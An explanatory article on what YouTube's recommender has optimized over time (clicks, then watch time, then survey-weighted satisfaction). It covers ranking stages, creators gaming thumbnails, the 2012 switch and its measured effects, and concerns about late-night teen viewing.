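# What YouTube's recommender optimizes: clicks, watch time and viewer satisfaction

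## How YouTube chooses videos and where an objective enters

YouTube, Google's video site, uses a recommender to choose which videos to show viewers on the homepage, beside or after a video, and in Shorts, its feed of short clips. Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that recommendations bring in more viewing than search or channel subscriptions do. When the company began building the recommender in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page for everyone. Few people watched those videos, and most viewing came from searches and links on other sites. YouTube has since changed the recommender's objective, the quantity it is designed to maximize, more than once. The objective was first clicks, then from March 2012 the time viewers spend watching, and later that time weighted by what viewers say in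 surveys.

The homepage, which viewers see when they open the site, mixes recommendations, news and videos from subscribed channels. Up Next is the panel of suggestions that accompanies a video, and the Shorts player runs short vertical videos one after another. According to YouTube's help pages, suggestions for what to watch next are based mainly on the video now playing, while the homepage relies mostly on the viewer's watch history. If a viewer turns that history off and has little from before, the homepage shows a search bar and a menu but no recommendations.

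When a creator uploads a video, YouTube notifies people who asked for notifications but doesn't otherwise send the video to an audience. It ranks videos when someone opens the app or switches on a television. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90 of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* covers a September 2026 interview in which Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, described this process. The system makes a ranking for that person at that moment, using watch history, time of day and device, so a video gets a new rank at every visit where it competes.

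### From billions of videos to a short list

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016), an early account of the system, describes two stages, with one model finding candidate videos and another ranking them. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes four stages in a large video recommender: generating candidates, predicting viewer behavior, combining the predictions into one score, and re-ranking.

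Candidate generation narrows the whole collection to a short list of videos that the viewer might plausibly want. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a candidate generator, now in use at YouTube, built from Gemini, Google's family of language models. Each video gets an identifier, a short string of codes computed from its content so that similar videos, and videos that people often watch together, have similar strings. The engineers then train the model further on watch histories and video descriptions so that it can handle the codes as if they were words. Given a viewer's recent watches (roughly the last 100 in one set of experiments), the model generates the identifiers of videos the viewer may click next, much as it would continue a sentence, and the system looks up the matching videos. Fewer than 5% of the identifiers it generates match no video.

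This generator adds its suggestions to a pool that other generators also fill. A video that none of them picks cannot be ranked or shown, however good it is. He et al. counted how many different videos it took to cover 95% of a generator's impressions, an impression being one showing of a video's title and thumbnail to one viewer. The new model's count was 2.6 times that of the best older model for long videos and 13 times for Shorts, so its impressions were spread over many more videos.

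A second model then predicts what the viewer would do with each candidate, such as how likely they are to click and how many minutes they would watch after clicking. Engineers call it a multitask model because one network makes several predictions at once. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking system of this kind and two difficulties in building it. The objectives compete with one another, and the records of past behavior are biased because people can only click on what an earlier ranking showed them.

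Next the system turns the predictions into one number per video and sorts by it. The simplest recipe, which Wu and colleagues give as an example of what large platforms do, is a weighted sum:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each *s* is a prediction and each *w* is a weight that engineers set or tune. YouTube, too, used a hand-designed formula until Wu and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network that learns to combine the predictions. They launched it first on the page where a video plays, then on the homepage and in Shorts.

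Re-ranking comes last and adjusts the sorted list for qualities of the whole list, such as variety. For example, ten clips of the same match might each score highly but make a poor page together.

### Four things called "the objective"

Engineers use "objective" to mean the quantity they train a model or tune a ranking to maximize. In discussions of YouTube the word has four meanings, and people who disagree about whether the site "optimizes for watch time" may not be able to settle the question if they are using different ones.

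One is the target of training, meaning what a model learns to predict. For their candidate generator, He and colleagues took logs of the videos that viewers had clicked and trained the model to make this quantity small:

−r × log P(clicked video | viewer's context and history)

P is the probability the model gave the video the viewer clicked, so the penalty grows as P shrinks. The factor *r* is a "handcrafted" reward that makes some clicks count more than others. In practice, the engineers saved computation by using *r* to decide which clicks to sample for training, then counting the sampled clicks equally. In their scaling experiments, they selected clicks using signals of both engagement (what viewers do, such as clicking and watching) and satisfaction. The model therefore learns to predict the kinds of clicks selected for training.

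Any preference for long viewing comes from the score, also called the objective, and not from accurate predictions of watch time. Raising the weight on predicted minutes moves long videos up the list without changing any prediction. Beaupré said that the weighting varies between people and, for the same person, from one moment to another: time spent may matter more on a television, and a like or dislike may carry more information on a phone, where pressing the button is easier. In the network that Wu and colleagues built, training and scoring are harder to separate because the model also learns how to combine the predictions. It learns to increase the total of a reward, a number that the system receives for each recommendation. The main reward is viewers' satisfaction with what they watched.

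An objective also enters through the metric that decides whether a change goes live. YouTube tests changes in live A/B experiments, which give randomly chosen viewers the changed system and compare them with other viewers. YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations* mentions user feedback and the judgments of outside raters as further inputs. The test metric is arguably the most powerful of the four, since it filters every change engineers try, whatever they trained the models to predict. Wu and colleagues judged their network by a metric of long-term cumulative user satisfaction, and its first version beat the old formula by 0.21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. The tests ran for about a week, so this "long-term" metric was one that could be computed from about a week of data.

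Different metrics can also give conflicting results for the same change. For long videos, the new generator that He and colleagues built had 1.42 times the click-through rate (the share of impressions that viewers click) of the older model, but only 0.72 times the minutes per view. If every click counts as one view, the new model's minutes per impression were about the same, at 1.02 times the older model's. An engineer would therefore launch the new model based on clicks, reject it based on minutes per view, and see almost no difference in minutes per impression. He and colleagues also report a live test that added the new model's suggestions to the existing pool. They measured engaged users, click-through rate, views and satisfaction, and all four rose, with satisfaction with long videos up 0.06%.

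Finally, the company sets goals for itself. YouTube tells creators that its algorithm aims to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". More than a decade ago, the company had a goal measured in hours. Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026) covers a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction, in which the plaintiff's lawyer pressed Goodrow about a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. Goodrow replied that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time". The goal and the denial can be reconciled, because a company can set a target in hours while its ranking formula gives weight to several things. It can also drop the target while predicted minutes keep their weight in the score. Neither the old goal nor the denial shows what engineers trained the models to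 predict.

Nobody can directly measure long-term satisfaction, let alone a video's value to the person who watched it. Training targets, scores and test metrics therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Across ordinary videos, a proxy such as clicks rises and falls roughly with the goal, because people tend to click on things they go on to enjoy. But selecting the videos with the highest click rates from among billions will also turn up some that earn clicks in other ways, such as with a misleading thumbnail, and creators who notice this will make more of them.

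### Four invented videos

This table illustrates the gap between proxy and goal, using four videos and figures that are all invented.

| Video | Clicks per 1,000 impressions | Minutes watched per click | Viewers who would give 4 or 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, misleading fight clip | 120 | 0.5 | 10% |
| B, real match highlights | 50 | 6 | 80% |
| C, sensational compilation | 60 | 12 | 30% |
| D, conspiracy documentary | 40 | 12 | 85% |

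The columns follow three questions from a YouTube leaflet on how it gauges a video's performance: whether viewers choose the video, how long they watch, and whether they enjoy it. The percentages refer to people who clicked. So Video B has a click-through rate of 5%, people who click stay six minutes on average, and four in five would rate it highly if asked.

Viewers click on A expecting a fight, don't get one, and leave within half a minute. They watch C for twelve minutes, but most would not rate that time highly afterwards. D is the difficult case because viewers keep watching and like it, but what it tells them is false, and no column of the table would show that. Goodrow acknowledges that someone may report being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and that YouTube still does not want to recommend it.

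### How good the evidence is

Papers by YouTube and Google engineers are the best evidence of what the recommender optimizes. They describe systems that ran on the site, including the mathematics and often test results with error margins. But they are incomplete, because Google decides what to publish and each paper covers one component at one point in time.

Court records and news coverage of them come second. A trial can bring out internal documents that a company would never have published, and witnesses testify under oath. But lawyers choose the documents to win the case, and a jury rules on liability. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury in the Los Angeles case held the two companies responsible for a young woman's depression and anxiety and awarded $6 million. That verdict does not show which quantity the ranking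 maximized.

Company statements rank below both, although they are the natural source for YouTube's stated goals and the dates of its changes. PPC Land points out that Beaupré's interviewer works for YouTube, that the interview ran on a company channel, and that it came with no supporting data. Beaupré said, for instance, that YouTube recommends longer videos because people watching on televisions want them. PPC Land had reported in December 2025 that a new home feed layout gave fewer slots to long videos and more to Shorts. Outsiders cannot separate viewer demand from the effects of the company's design choices.

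Outside audits are independent and record what the recommender shows, so they are valuable evidence of its effects. They are the weakest of the four on its objective, because an auditor sees only the output and has to infer the rest. ArtsJournal's *How YouTube's Algorithmic Suggestions Work* summarizes an audit by Pew, an American research center, in which 64% of recommendations went to videos with more than a million views. Pew used bots, about which YouTube knew very little, so this result doesn't establish that the objective rewards popularity. The system may simply fall back on popular videos when it has no viewing history.

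### Timeline

- 2008: YouTube begins building its recommender, at first with one popularity ranking for everybody.
- 2011: The company concludes that a click does not mean the viewer watched, and starts keeping racy and violent videos out of recommendations.
- March 2012: Watch time enters the ranking.
- 2016: The target year for a billion hours a day. Covington and Adams publish their account of the two-stage system.
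- January 2019: YouTube announces that it will demote "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. By March 2021, according to YouTube, the policy covers every market where it operates.
- September 2021: Goodrow describes "valued watch time", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars. The surveys behind it are older.
- October 2024: Wu and colleagues present the learned ranking function, with satisfaction as its main reward.
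- March 2026: The Los Angeles jury finds against Meta and Google, as Michigan Public reports.

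## Clicks and views as the measure, up to 2012

Viewers decide whether to click before seeing any of the video, based only on its title and thumbnail. *Smart Thumbnails on YouTube* (Ižo and Yagnik, 2009) calls the thumbnail the first visual information a user gets. A click therefore measures how much the title and thumbnail appealed to the viewer, compared with whatever else was on the page. It doesn't measure whether the video delivered what its title promised, or whether the viewer was glad to have watched it. In an April 2012 radio interview with WNYC Studios, Goodrow, then YouTube's engineering director, gave the example of a camera shop. He said a salesperson can tell a customer which camera most people buy, but a better recommendation would draw on how much the buyers liked it afterwards.

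Views are nearly the same measure as clicks, since clicking on a video starts a view, and Goodrow has used both words for what YouTube maximized in this period. Unlike click-through rate, total views don't correct for how often YouTube showed a video, and they also rise when one viewer has to open several videos to find the right one.

By click-through rate, the four invented videos rank in the order A (120 clicks per 1,000 impressions), C (60), B (50), D (40). A, the fight clip with no fight, comes first, although only 12 of the 120 people who clicked would give it four or five stars. For B, the real highlights, 40 of 50 would. D, the conspiracy documentary, comes last only because its title and thumbnail attract fewer people, and its false claims don't affect its rank.

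### One ranking for everyone, then related videos

The popularity ranking of 2008 used views crudely. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, Goodrow gives the example of a person who mostly watches cooking videos but is shown sports and music videos because those have the most views. YouTube then began comparing viewers' habits. If people who like certain tennis videos also enjoy jazz videos, the system may suggest jazz to someone who likes the same tennis videos but has never watched a jazz video.

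Davidson, Liebald and colleagues (2010), in *The YouTube video recommendation system*, explain how this worked on the homepage. The system looked at viewing sessions over a period, usually 24 hours, and counted how often each pair of videos occurred in the same session. It then divided that count by a measure of how popular the two videos were overall. In the simplest version, the relatedness of videos *i* and *j* is

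r(i, j) = cᵢⱼ / (cᵢ × cⱼ)

where cᵢⱼ is the number of times people watched both in one session, and cᵢ and cⱼ are the total counts for each video. The division stops hits from appearing related to everything. Suppose 1,000 sessions include a tennis video. Of these, 100 also include a jazz video with 2,000 sessions in total, and 200 include a chart hit with a million. The raw count favors the hit by two to one, but after the division the jazz video scores 250 times higher.

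To recommend videos to someone, the system started from those the person had watched, liked, rated, marked as favorites or added to a playlist. It collected videos related to those, then videos related to the new ones, because stopping after one step tended to produce very similar videos. It ranked the results by signs of quality (such as views, ratings and comments) and by closeness to the person's tastes, and limited how many could come from any one channel. Greg Linden, who had worked on Amazon's recommender, pointed out in *YouTube uses Amazon's recommendation algorithm* (2011) that this was a variation on a method Amazon developed in 1998. YouTube had previously used random walks, which move at random between videos that have viewers in common.

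Davidson and colleagues tested changes in live A/B experiments. They measured click-through rate and "long CTR", which counted only clicks that led the viewer to watch a substantial part of the video. They also tracked session length, the time before a viewer's first long watch, and the share of logged-in users for whom the system had any recommendations. But they gave their main result in clicks. Over three weeks, recommendations had a click-through rate 2.07 times that of the "Most Viewed" list, and they accounted for about 60% of clicks on homepage videos.

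The list of measures shows that YouTube's engineers were already separating clicks from watching in 2010. Davidson and colleagues also cautioned that someone who watches a whole video may not have liked it. This complicates the company's later story, in which Goodrow writes that YouTube learned in 2011 that a click doesn't mean the viewer watched. The change in 2011 was a much more powerful way of pursuing clicks.

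### A system built to maximize clicks

When Goodrow joined YouTube in 2011, the company had launched a machine-learning system for recommendations. "The objective of this system was to maximise the number of video views," he told Tandon, a journalist at the Indian magazine Businessworld. Views rose sharply and the team was pleased. Goodrow compared the system to a rocket booster, which makes a product go faster in whatever direction engineers point it.

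The older method counted pairs of videos, whereas a learned model can draw on everything recorded about a recommendation. BigDATAwire (2014) describes how Sibyl, a machine-learning system at Google, stored such records, with YouTube as an example. Each training example holds the page a person saw, the recommendations on it and the outcome, and a large site can produce hundreds of billions of them. Whether or not Sibyl was the system of 2011, a model that predicts clicks needs records of this kind. A standard way to train one is to label each impression *y* = 1 if the viewer clicked and 0 if not, and to adjust the predicted probability *p* so that this penalty is small on average:

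−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Such a model, trained on Video A, would correctly learn to predict 0.12. The problem is the label, which is 1 for every click, whether the viewer enjoyed the video or was disappointed.

Clicks were probably not the only measure. Will Video for Food, a blog about online video, reposted a statement that a YouTube employee wrote for creators who had lost traffic after a change to suggested videos in August 2011. According to the employee, the change raised videos with high "user engagement", which YouTube measured by "primarily CTR" (click-through rate) but also by time spent watching and other factors. So watch time already had some influence before March 2012, though a smaller one. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, published that month, says more simply that the system served videos based on the number of clicks they received. Both accounts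 put clicks first, but the employee's is the better guide to what the system used because it is more specific and dates from when the system was running.

### When a disappointed click counts as a success

For years, Goodrow has used the same example to explain the problem with measuring clicks and views. In the version he gave Tandon, someone searches for a boxing match and clicks on a video with a compelling thumbnail of the fight, but the video shows a person talking about it. The viewer gives up after 30 seconds or a minute and tries another, and clicks on four videos before reaching the real footage.

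By the measure used in 2011, this was a good session because the viewer clicked five times. If the footage had been at the top of the list, the viewer would have found it with one click, so a system that maximized views had reason to put the four decoys first. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) reports that the algorithm counted these views as successes, and that the team noticed people hopping quickly between videos when they could have been finishing long ones. Goodrow said that when the team looked at sessions, some of those with more views seemed to be the worst experiences for viewers. Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin made a similar point about clickbait in their 2016 paper on the recommender.

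In the 2012 and 2015 versions of the story, the event was a fight. In Goodrow's 2021 post, it is a Wimbledon match, discussed by a fan in a bedroom. The story is best read as an illustration, and Goodrow gives no figure for how common such sessions were. But optimizing for clicks and views would produce such sessions, and in August 2012 YouTube acknowledged that its discovery features had been "designed to drive views" and had rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks.

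### Creators who learned to produce clicks

Uploaders were gaming thumbnails before the machine-learning system existed. YouTube offered them a choice of three frames, taken 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the video. Sarno's *YouTube: more thumbnail selection for partners, less for everyone else* (2008) explains that people worked this out and inserted a misleading or sexual image at exactly those points. In December 2008, YouTube (2008) announced that an algorithm would choose the three frames, and reminded users that misleading titles and tags broke its rules. But it also let its partners, the creators who shared in advertising revenue, upload any image they liked, which gave the most control over thumbnails to the people who earned money from views.

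The best-known case is the "reply girls". According to The Daily Dot, they were roughly a dozen young women, plus a few automated accounts, who posted short video responses to popular videos, with the women wearing low-cut tops. Alejandra Gaitan and Megan Lee Heart ran two of the largest channels.

The reply girls first tried to get their videos suggested beside popular ones. At the time, YouTube let users post a video as a formal response to another, and Heart told LA Weekly that the algorithm would put such replies almost automatically at the top of the suggestions next to the original. Eördögh reported in *YouTube or boob tube?* in February 2012 that the women also copied all of the original's tags, the keywords an uploader attaches to a video. When the video-game commentators Yogscast replaced their tags with an insulting complaint about people copying tags, the reply girls copied the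 complaint. A place among the suggestions could bring a video many views. Zhou, Khemmarat and Gao (2010) found that search brought in more views overall, but that related-video recommendations were the main source of views for most videos. They also found that a video's views were strongly correlated with those of the videos that sent it the most traffic.

The women then needed thumbnails that would attract clicks. They framed their videos around their chests, and Heart added a neon arrow and a word such as "FAIL" in yellow capitals. Viewers who clicked got a few remarks that often made little sense, sometimes from someone who clearly hadn't watched the original video. Many viewers pressed the dislike button, which seems to have helped the videos' ranking. Gawker's Max Read, quoted in HuffPost's *Alejandra Gaitain And YouTube ‘Reply Girls'*, reported that mass dislikes pushed a video further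 up the related list. Read saw some logic in this, because a politician's reply to the president will collect dislikes from the other party and still be a relevant reply. Eördögh adds in *Confessions of a reply girl* that angry comments also raised the ranking. These accounts of dislikes and comments come from outsiders and are less certain than the evidence on clicks.

The women also relied on volume, each making between five and 15 videos a day. Heart said the income was roughly $2,000 per million views. At that rate, the 47 million views on her main channel would have earned about $94,000. Gaitan gave a figure of about $15,000 a month, which would take 7.5 million views a month at Heart's rate. Gaitan's channel had collected 12 million views in its first seven or eight months, so her figure may describe only the best months.

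Tags and replies got these videos onto the page, so the reliance on clicks was only part of the problem. But once the videos were there, a ranking based mainly on clicks had little basis for demoting them. It also didn't account for the effect on people who didn't click. One listener told On the Media, a WNYC radio program, that she had never opened a reply girl's video, but that they crowded out animal videos she might have wanted to see. The click data recorded this, at most, as an impression without a click.

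The women received death threats for doing what many others on the site also did. Eördögh notes that prominent male YouTubers had built audiences with thumbnails of scantily clad women, and LA Weekly found some of Heart's techniques in the handbook that YouTube gave creators. In 2013 YouTube closed the video-response feature. Dunn's *YouTube puts an end to the ‘reply girls’ reign of spam* reports that the company's reason was a click-through rate of four in a million. One creator objected that he had regularly posted responses to his own videos to lead viewers from one to another. The feature could have worked for him even though the average click rate was low.

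### Where clicks are a good guide

Goodrow still calls a click a strong indication that the viewer will find a video satisfying, because "you wouldn't click on something you don't want to watch". Viewers are indeed selective. PPC Land reports that even subscribers skip about 90% of the uploads in their feed. Every impression also provides data, because the viewer either clicks or doesn't, while only some viewers take the trouble to rate or comment. If a video's true click-through rate is 5%, an estimate from 1,000 impressions will typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points, and one from 100,000 impressions by about 0.07. YouTube can therefore learn quickly whether a new video appeals to people.

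The defense holds where the title and thumbnail tell viewers what they will get. Someone choosing between two songs they know, or the next episode of a series, knows most of what matters before clicking. The defense probably also holds for Davidson and colleagues' comparison, because misleading thumbnails could draw clicks in the "Most Viewed" list too and so are unlikely to explain the doubling.

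Clicks fail as a measure when a video's title and thumbnail don't match its content, and more data doesn't help. A million impressions of Video A would establish very precisely that 12% of people click on it. Those people did want to watch a fight, so Goodrow's remark is true of what they expected, but it doesn't cover what the video showed them.

The share of honest thumbnails can also change, because creators respond to what the ranking rewards. After YouTube switched to watch time and views fell, one creator phoned Goodrow to ask why the company had done this to him. Goodrow told Business Insider that the man had quit his job to make what Goodrow called misleading videos and would now have to go back to work.

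## Watch time and the switch of 2012

Watch time is the number of minutes people spend watching. In March 2012 YouTube made it the main measure for choosing recommendations, reasoning that a misleading thumbnail can attract clicks but can't keep people watching. This changes the ranking of the four invented videos. Multiplying clicks per 1,000 impressions by minutes per click gives 720 minutes for the sensational compilation (C), 480 for the conspiracy documentary (D), 300 for the real highlights (B), and 60 for the clip that falsely promises a fight (A).

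A drops from first place to last, which is what YouTube wanted. But C now scores more than twice as high as B, even though most people who click on C would not rate it highly. D moves up from last place to second because the people who click on it stay for twelve minutes.

### Minutes, completion and sessions

"Watch time" can mean several things. Average view duration is the minutes watched divided by the number of views. Retention is the share of a video's length that viewers watch. Session watch time is the total time a person spends watching videos in one visit.

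These measures can rank the same videos differently. Suppose everyone who plays a two-minute song hears it to the end, while people who open a 20-minute lecture leave after six minutes. The song has higher retention (100% versus 30%), but the lecture has more minutes per view (six versus two). If the song's listeners then play other songs for 15 minutes and the lecture's viewers close the site, the song has the longer session time (17 minutes versus six).

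Total minutes can also rise while minutes per view fall. Search Engine Journal reports that in a sample from Metricool, a social media analytics company, average view duration fell from 3.98 to 2.51 minutes. Minutes watched per post still rose 11% because each post had more views.

In August 2012, YouTube told creators that it was optimizing for "how a video contributes to a longer viewing session", counting the next view and the ones after it. In its March announcement, it had mentioned only "time watched". The company also warned creators who had shortened their videos to raise retention that this would not help.

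Session time is hard to use because the system has to determine how much of a session to credit to each video. Suppose the viewer in Goodrow's boxing story spends half a minute on each of the four decoys and six minutes on the real footage. That session lasts eight minutes, but it would have lasted six if the footage had come first, so the decoys would score higher on a simple total. They would score lower only if they drove some people away, or if people who found the fight at once went on to watch something else. Both seem likely, but the system has to estimate these effects, and YouTube didn't tell creators how it did that.

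The early measure may also have had a ceiling. MediaPost's *As Views Plummet, YouTube Focuses on Engagement* (2012), which summarizes an article in the trade paper Ad Age, reports that YouTube had tracked the length of views only up to 30 seconds and now tracked two to three minutes. With a three-minute ceiling, C would score 180, B 150, D 120 and A 60, so the real highlights would overtake the conspiracy documentary and come close to the compilation. A ceiling would have limited the reward for very long videos, but YouTube's own posts don't mention one, so it is uncertain whether it existed.

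### From an email to the search results

The idea was about six months old when YouTube announced it. John Doerr, an early investor in Google, tells the story in his 2018 book *Measure What Matters*, which is retold and quoted in a critical blog essay, *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*. In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders: "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time". He argued that longer viewing meant a more satisfied audience, which would bring in more advertising and then more creators. He won the argument in March 2012. The new recommender drew on work by Jim McFadden, a Google engineer whose system was first expected to increase the number of videos people watched. YouTube could therefore keep much of the existing system and change what it maximized.

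On March 12, 2012, YouTube announced that it would give more weight to time watched when choosing related and recommended videos, "starting next week". It compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it. Clicks would still count, but engagement would become the leading indicator. Business Insider and Ad Age both date the change to March 15, three days after the announcement, so it can only be dated to mid-March.

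YouTube's *Analytics Engagement Report Available for Download*, published a week after the announcement, offered partners a report of estimated total watch time for each video and channel. In October, YouTube began adjusting its search ranking in the same way and said experiments had produced "less clicking, more watching".

### What happened to views and viewing time

Views fell by about 20% in one day. Goodrow told Business Insider that he alternated between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising. Tandon reports that the rise in watch time was the second largest in YouTube's history, after the one that followed its move to Google's search system, and that most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear. Both accounts report that watch time rose, but neither gives a figure, and both rely on the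 company's own data.

Comscore, a company that measures online audiences, provides some outside evidence. The table gives daily averages for Google's sites, mainly YouTube, calculated from the US figures in Comscore (2011) for March 2011 and in Comscore's later releases for December 2011 and February, March and April 2012.

| Month | Videos per day | Minutes per day | Minutes per video |
|---|---|---|---|
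| March 2011 | – | 1.27 billion | – |
| December 2011 | 706 million | 2.39 billion | 3.39 |
| February 2012 | 575 million | 2.13 billion | 3.70 |
| March 2012 | 508 million | 2.00 billion | 3.94 |
| April 2012 | 567 million | 2.29 billion | 4.03 |

In May 2012 the trade press cited a 28% fall in views since December and a 57% rise in minutes watched over a year as signs that the switch was working. Both figures match Comscore's data, but the switch was made on March 15 and can't explain most of either change. About two-thirds of the fall in daily views had happened by February. Minutes had also grown before the switch, and people watched more per day in December than in March or April.

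Comparing February with April gives a better, though still rough, test. The number of videos per day was almost the same, while minutes per day rose by 7%. This modest rise fits YouTube's account, but other things may have caused it. The same policy may also have caused some of the earlier change, since YouTube had been experimenting before the announcement and Softpedia (2012) dates YouTube's shift toward watch time to the start of the year.

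VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* follows the Comscore data over a longer period, from September 2011 to September 2012. Monthly minutes per viewer on YouTube rose 11%, from 378 to 419, with a peak of 525 in July. Across all the sites that Comscore tracked, they rose 20%, so Americans' viewing elsewhere grew faster. This doesn't refute the company's claim, because Comscore covered only US homes and workplaces in these months, and Tandon reports that about 80% of YouTube's views come from other countries.

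Accounts also differ on how much longer people watched each video. Business Insider, citing AdWeek, reports that the average rose from one minute to four in a year. This is probably a misreading. 1x57's blog post *YouTube is dropping in monthly views* quotes the Ad Age article as saying that the average view had "grown a full minute to four minutes", which means from three minutes to four. Softpedia's figures are 2.96 minutes in March 2011 and 3.95 a year later.

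Comscore's totals for March 2012 support the later figure, giving an average of 3.94 minutes per view. The earlier figure is harder to check because Comscore's March 2011 release doesn't count individual videos, but an average of one minute would require more than 39 billion views that month. The count was only 21.9 billion in December 2011, when people were watching far more. The rise from about three minutes to four is therefore much better supported, and about three-quarters of it came before the switch, since the average had reached 3.70 minutes by February 2012.

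### Does more time mean more value?

YouTube had a reason for thinking that watch time was good for viewers. Goodrow told Tandon that "people's time is precious to them", and that if they spend more of it on YouTube, the site must be providing more value. As an argument, this runs:

1. People's time is scarce.
2. People spend scarce time on things they value.
3. Therefore, if people spend more time on YouTube, they are getting more value from it.

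The first premise is hard to deny. The second holds for much of ordinary viewing, since someone who doesn't like a video can leave. Digiday's *Facebook has a ‘view’ problem, which is good news for YouTube* gives an example of how much can be learned from whether viewers stay. The YouTuber Hank Green posted the same video on both sites and got about 300,000 views on YouTube and 150,000 on Facebook. After 30 seconds, 86% of the YouTube viewers were still watching, but only 21% of the Facebook viewers were, so about eight times as many people stayed on YouTube. The two sites counted views differently, and Facebook started videos automatically, so many of its viewers had probably never chosen to watch.

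Late-night viewing is a problem for the second premise, that people spend scarce time on what they value. A teenager who watches videos for an hour after midnight on a school night loses sleep they badly need. They may not value the videos more than the sleep, because people also keep watching when they haven't decided to stop.

YouTube's staff knew of this problem. *YouTube: Addiction Inc.* (2026), by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, collects internal documents from the lawsuits over social media addiction. In a 2018 strategy document, the company estimated that about 7% of teenagers on YouTube watched past midnight on school nights, and that about 10% of users aged 13 to 24, or 32 million people, habitually watched for more than two hours a day. Product managers later described "prolonged unintentional use", which takes time from sleep and friends, as one of the two biggest challenges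 for teenagers' wellbeing on the site. If teenagers watch unintentionally, their watch time is poor evidence of what they value.

The quotations are valuable evidence, but the group overstates what they show. It treats one passage as proof that the endless feed directly causes lost sleep, but the passage describes concerns about short videos. In 2021, the product manager remarked that a feature for late-night use offered a lower return on investment than other projects. The group presents this as a decision to put profit before sleep, though the quoted words don't specify what kind of return the manager meant. The 7% figure also doesn't show how many of those teenagers wished they had gone to bed.

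In court, Goodrow agreed that children should not lose sleep watching YouTube, and Channels TV reports that he gave this as the reason for its viewing timers and break reminders. This implies that some minutes are bad for the viewer, which a plain count of minutes can't reflect. But long viewing isn't always a mistake. *YouTube VP Says 5-6 Hours Daily 'Very Good' For His Kids* (Clough, 2026) reports Goodrow's testimony that he had let his own children watch for that long. However, a survey covered by Advanced Television found that more than half of young viewers think they spend too much time watching social video. Someone can enjoy every video in an evening and still regret the time spent, which total watch time doesn't measure.

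Padded videos are a problem even if both premises are true. Suppose a two-minute video and an eight-minute video both show how to fix a dripping tap, but the longer one has a long introduction and leaves the useful part until the end. Viewers of both fix the tap. The longer video gets four times the watch time and leaves its viewers six minutes worse off. They valued the repair enough to sit through the padding, so premise 2 holds, but the extra minutes didn't benefit them.

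The conclusion therefore follows only if value grows with the number of minutes. But if time is scarce, a service that gives people what they want in less time is better, other things being equal. Goodrow seemed to accept this in court when he said that YouTube wants people to watch what they want "as quickly as possible every time". He was talking about time spent looking for a video, but the same reasoning applies to a video that takes eight minutes to deliver two minutes of content.

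Watch time is good at detecting videos that viewers abandon. When someone leaves a video after half a minute, it probably didn't give them what they expected, unless it answered their question very quickly. YouTube's evidence from 2011 was about abandoned videos like these. An objective that adds up minutes also treats twelve minutes of viewing as worth twice as much as six, and it is much less clear that this is right.

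### Longer viewing and advertising

YouTube was open about the commercial side of the change. In its August 2012 post, it said that more viewing would create more opportunities for its partners to earn revenue, and it told creators that more time spent on their videos meant "more revenue for you". YouTube also earns more, as Business Insider explained, because a longer view gives it more chances to insert an advertisement and people who spend more time on the site see more of them.

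Advertisers also preferred viewers who stayed. TweakTown's *YouTube views falling as time spent increases* quotes Eli Goodman of Comscore, who said that advertising works better when someone is "in an engaged state". The article adds that YouTube had been showing an advertisement about every seven minutes and was replacing this rule with an equation of several hundred variables, meant to detect when a viewer was engaged. YouTube had also put $100 million into new channels. Softpedia links the move to longer, better-produced videos to YouTube's finances, noting that the site had never made a profit, as far as Google had revealed, and that advertisers were reluctant to appear beside many of its amateur clips.

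The link between minutes per view and revenue is still visible. In the Metricool sample, estimated advertising revenue per post fell from $2.65 to $1.20 as views became shorter, even though total minutes rose. Metricool links the drop in revenue to the shorter views.

A company can profit from a measure and also believe that it is good for users. Discouraging misleading thumbnails served both YouTube and its viewers, since a disappointed viewer sees few advertisements. But late-night viewing and padded videos add minutes that YouTube can sell to advertisers whether or not viewers are glad they watched. In those cases YouTube had a financial reason not to notice that its measure was failing. YouTube also wanted to grow. In the August post it observed that people watched over four billion hours of YouTube a month, while the average household watched several hours of television a day, and it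 hoped to become "the most important media in more people's lives".

### A billion hours a day

A few months after the switch, YouTube's leaders made watch time a company-wide target. According to The Information, Salar Kamangar, then chief executive, and his lieutenants decided in the fall of 2012 to raise it tenfold, to a billion hours a day, by the end of 2016. They told employees that the target mattered more than other measures, including revenue, and would guide every major decision. The blog essay, retelling Doerr, says that Shishir Mehrotra, YouTube's technical leader, announced the target at a leadership meeting that year. *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) dates the goal to 2013, but the two more detailed accounts agree on 2012.

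Four billion hours a month is about 130 million a day, so a billion hours a day was nearer to eight times the level of August 2012 than ten. The leaders compared the goal with television: a billion hours would be equal to about 20% of the time the world spent watching it. In a podcast by Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, Doerr praised YouTube for choosing hours as its goal, "not revenues, not ads". He described the target fairly, but more hours also meant more advertising, as Goodrow had argued in 2011.

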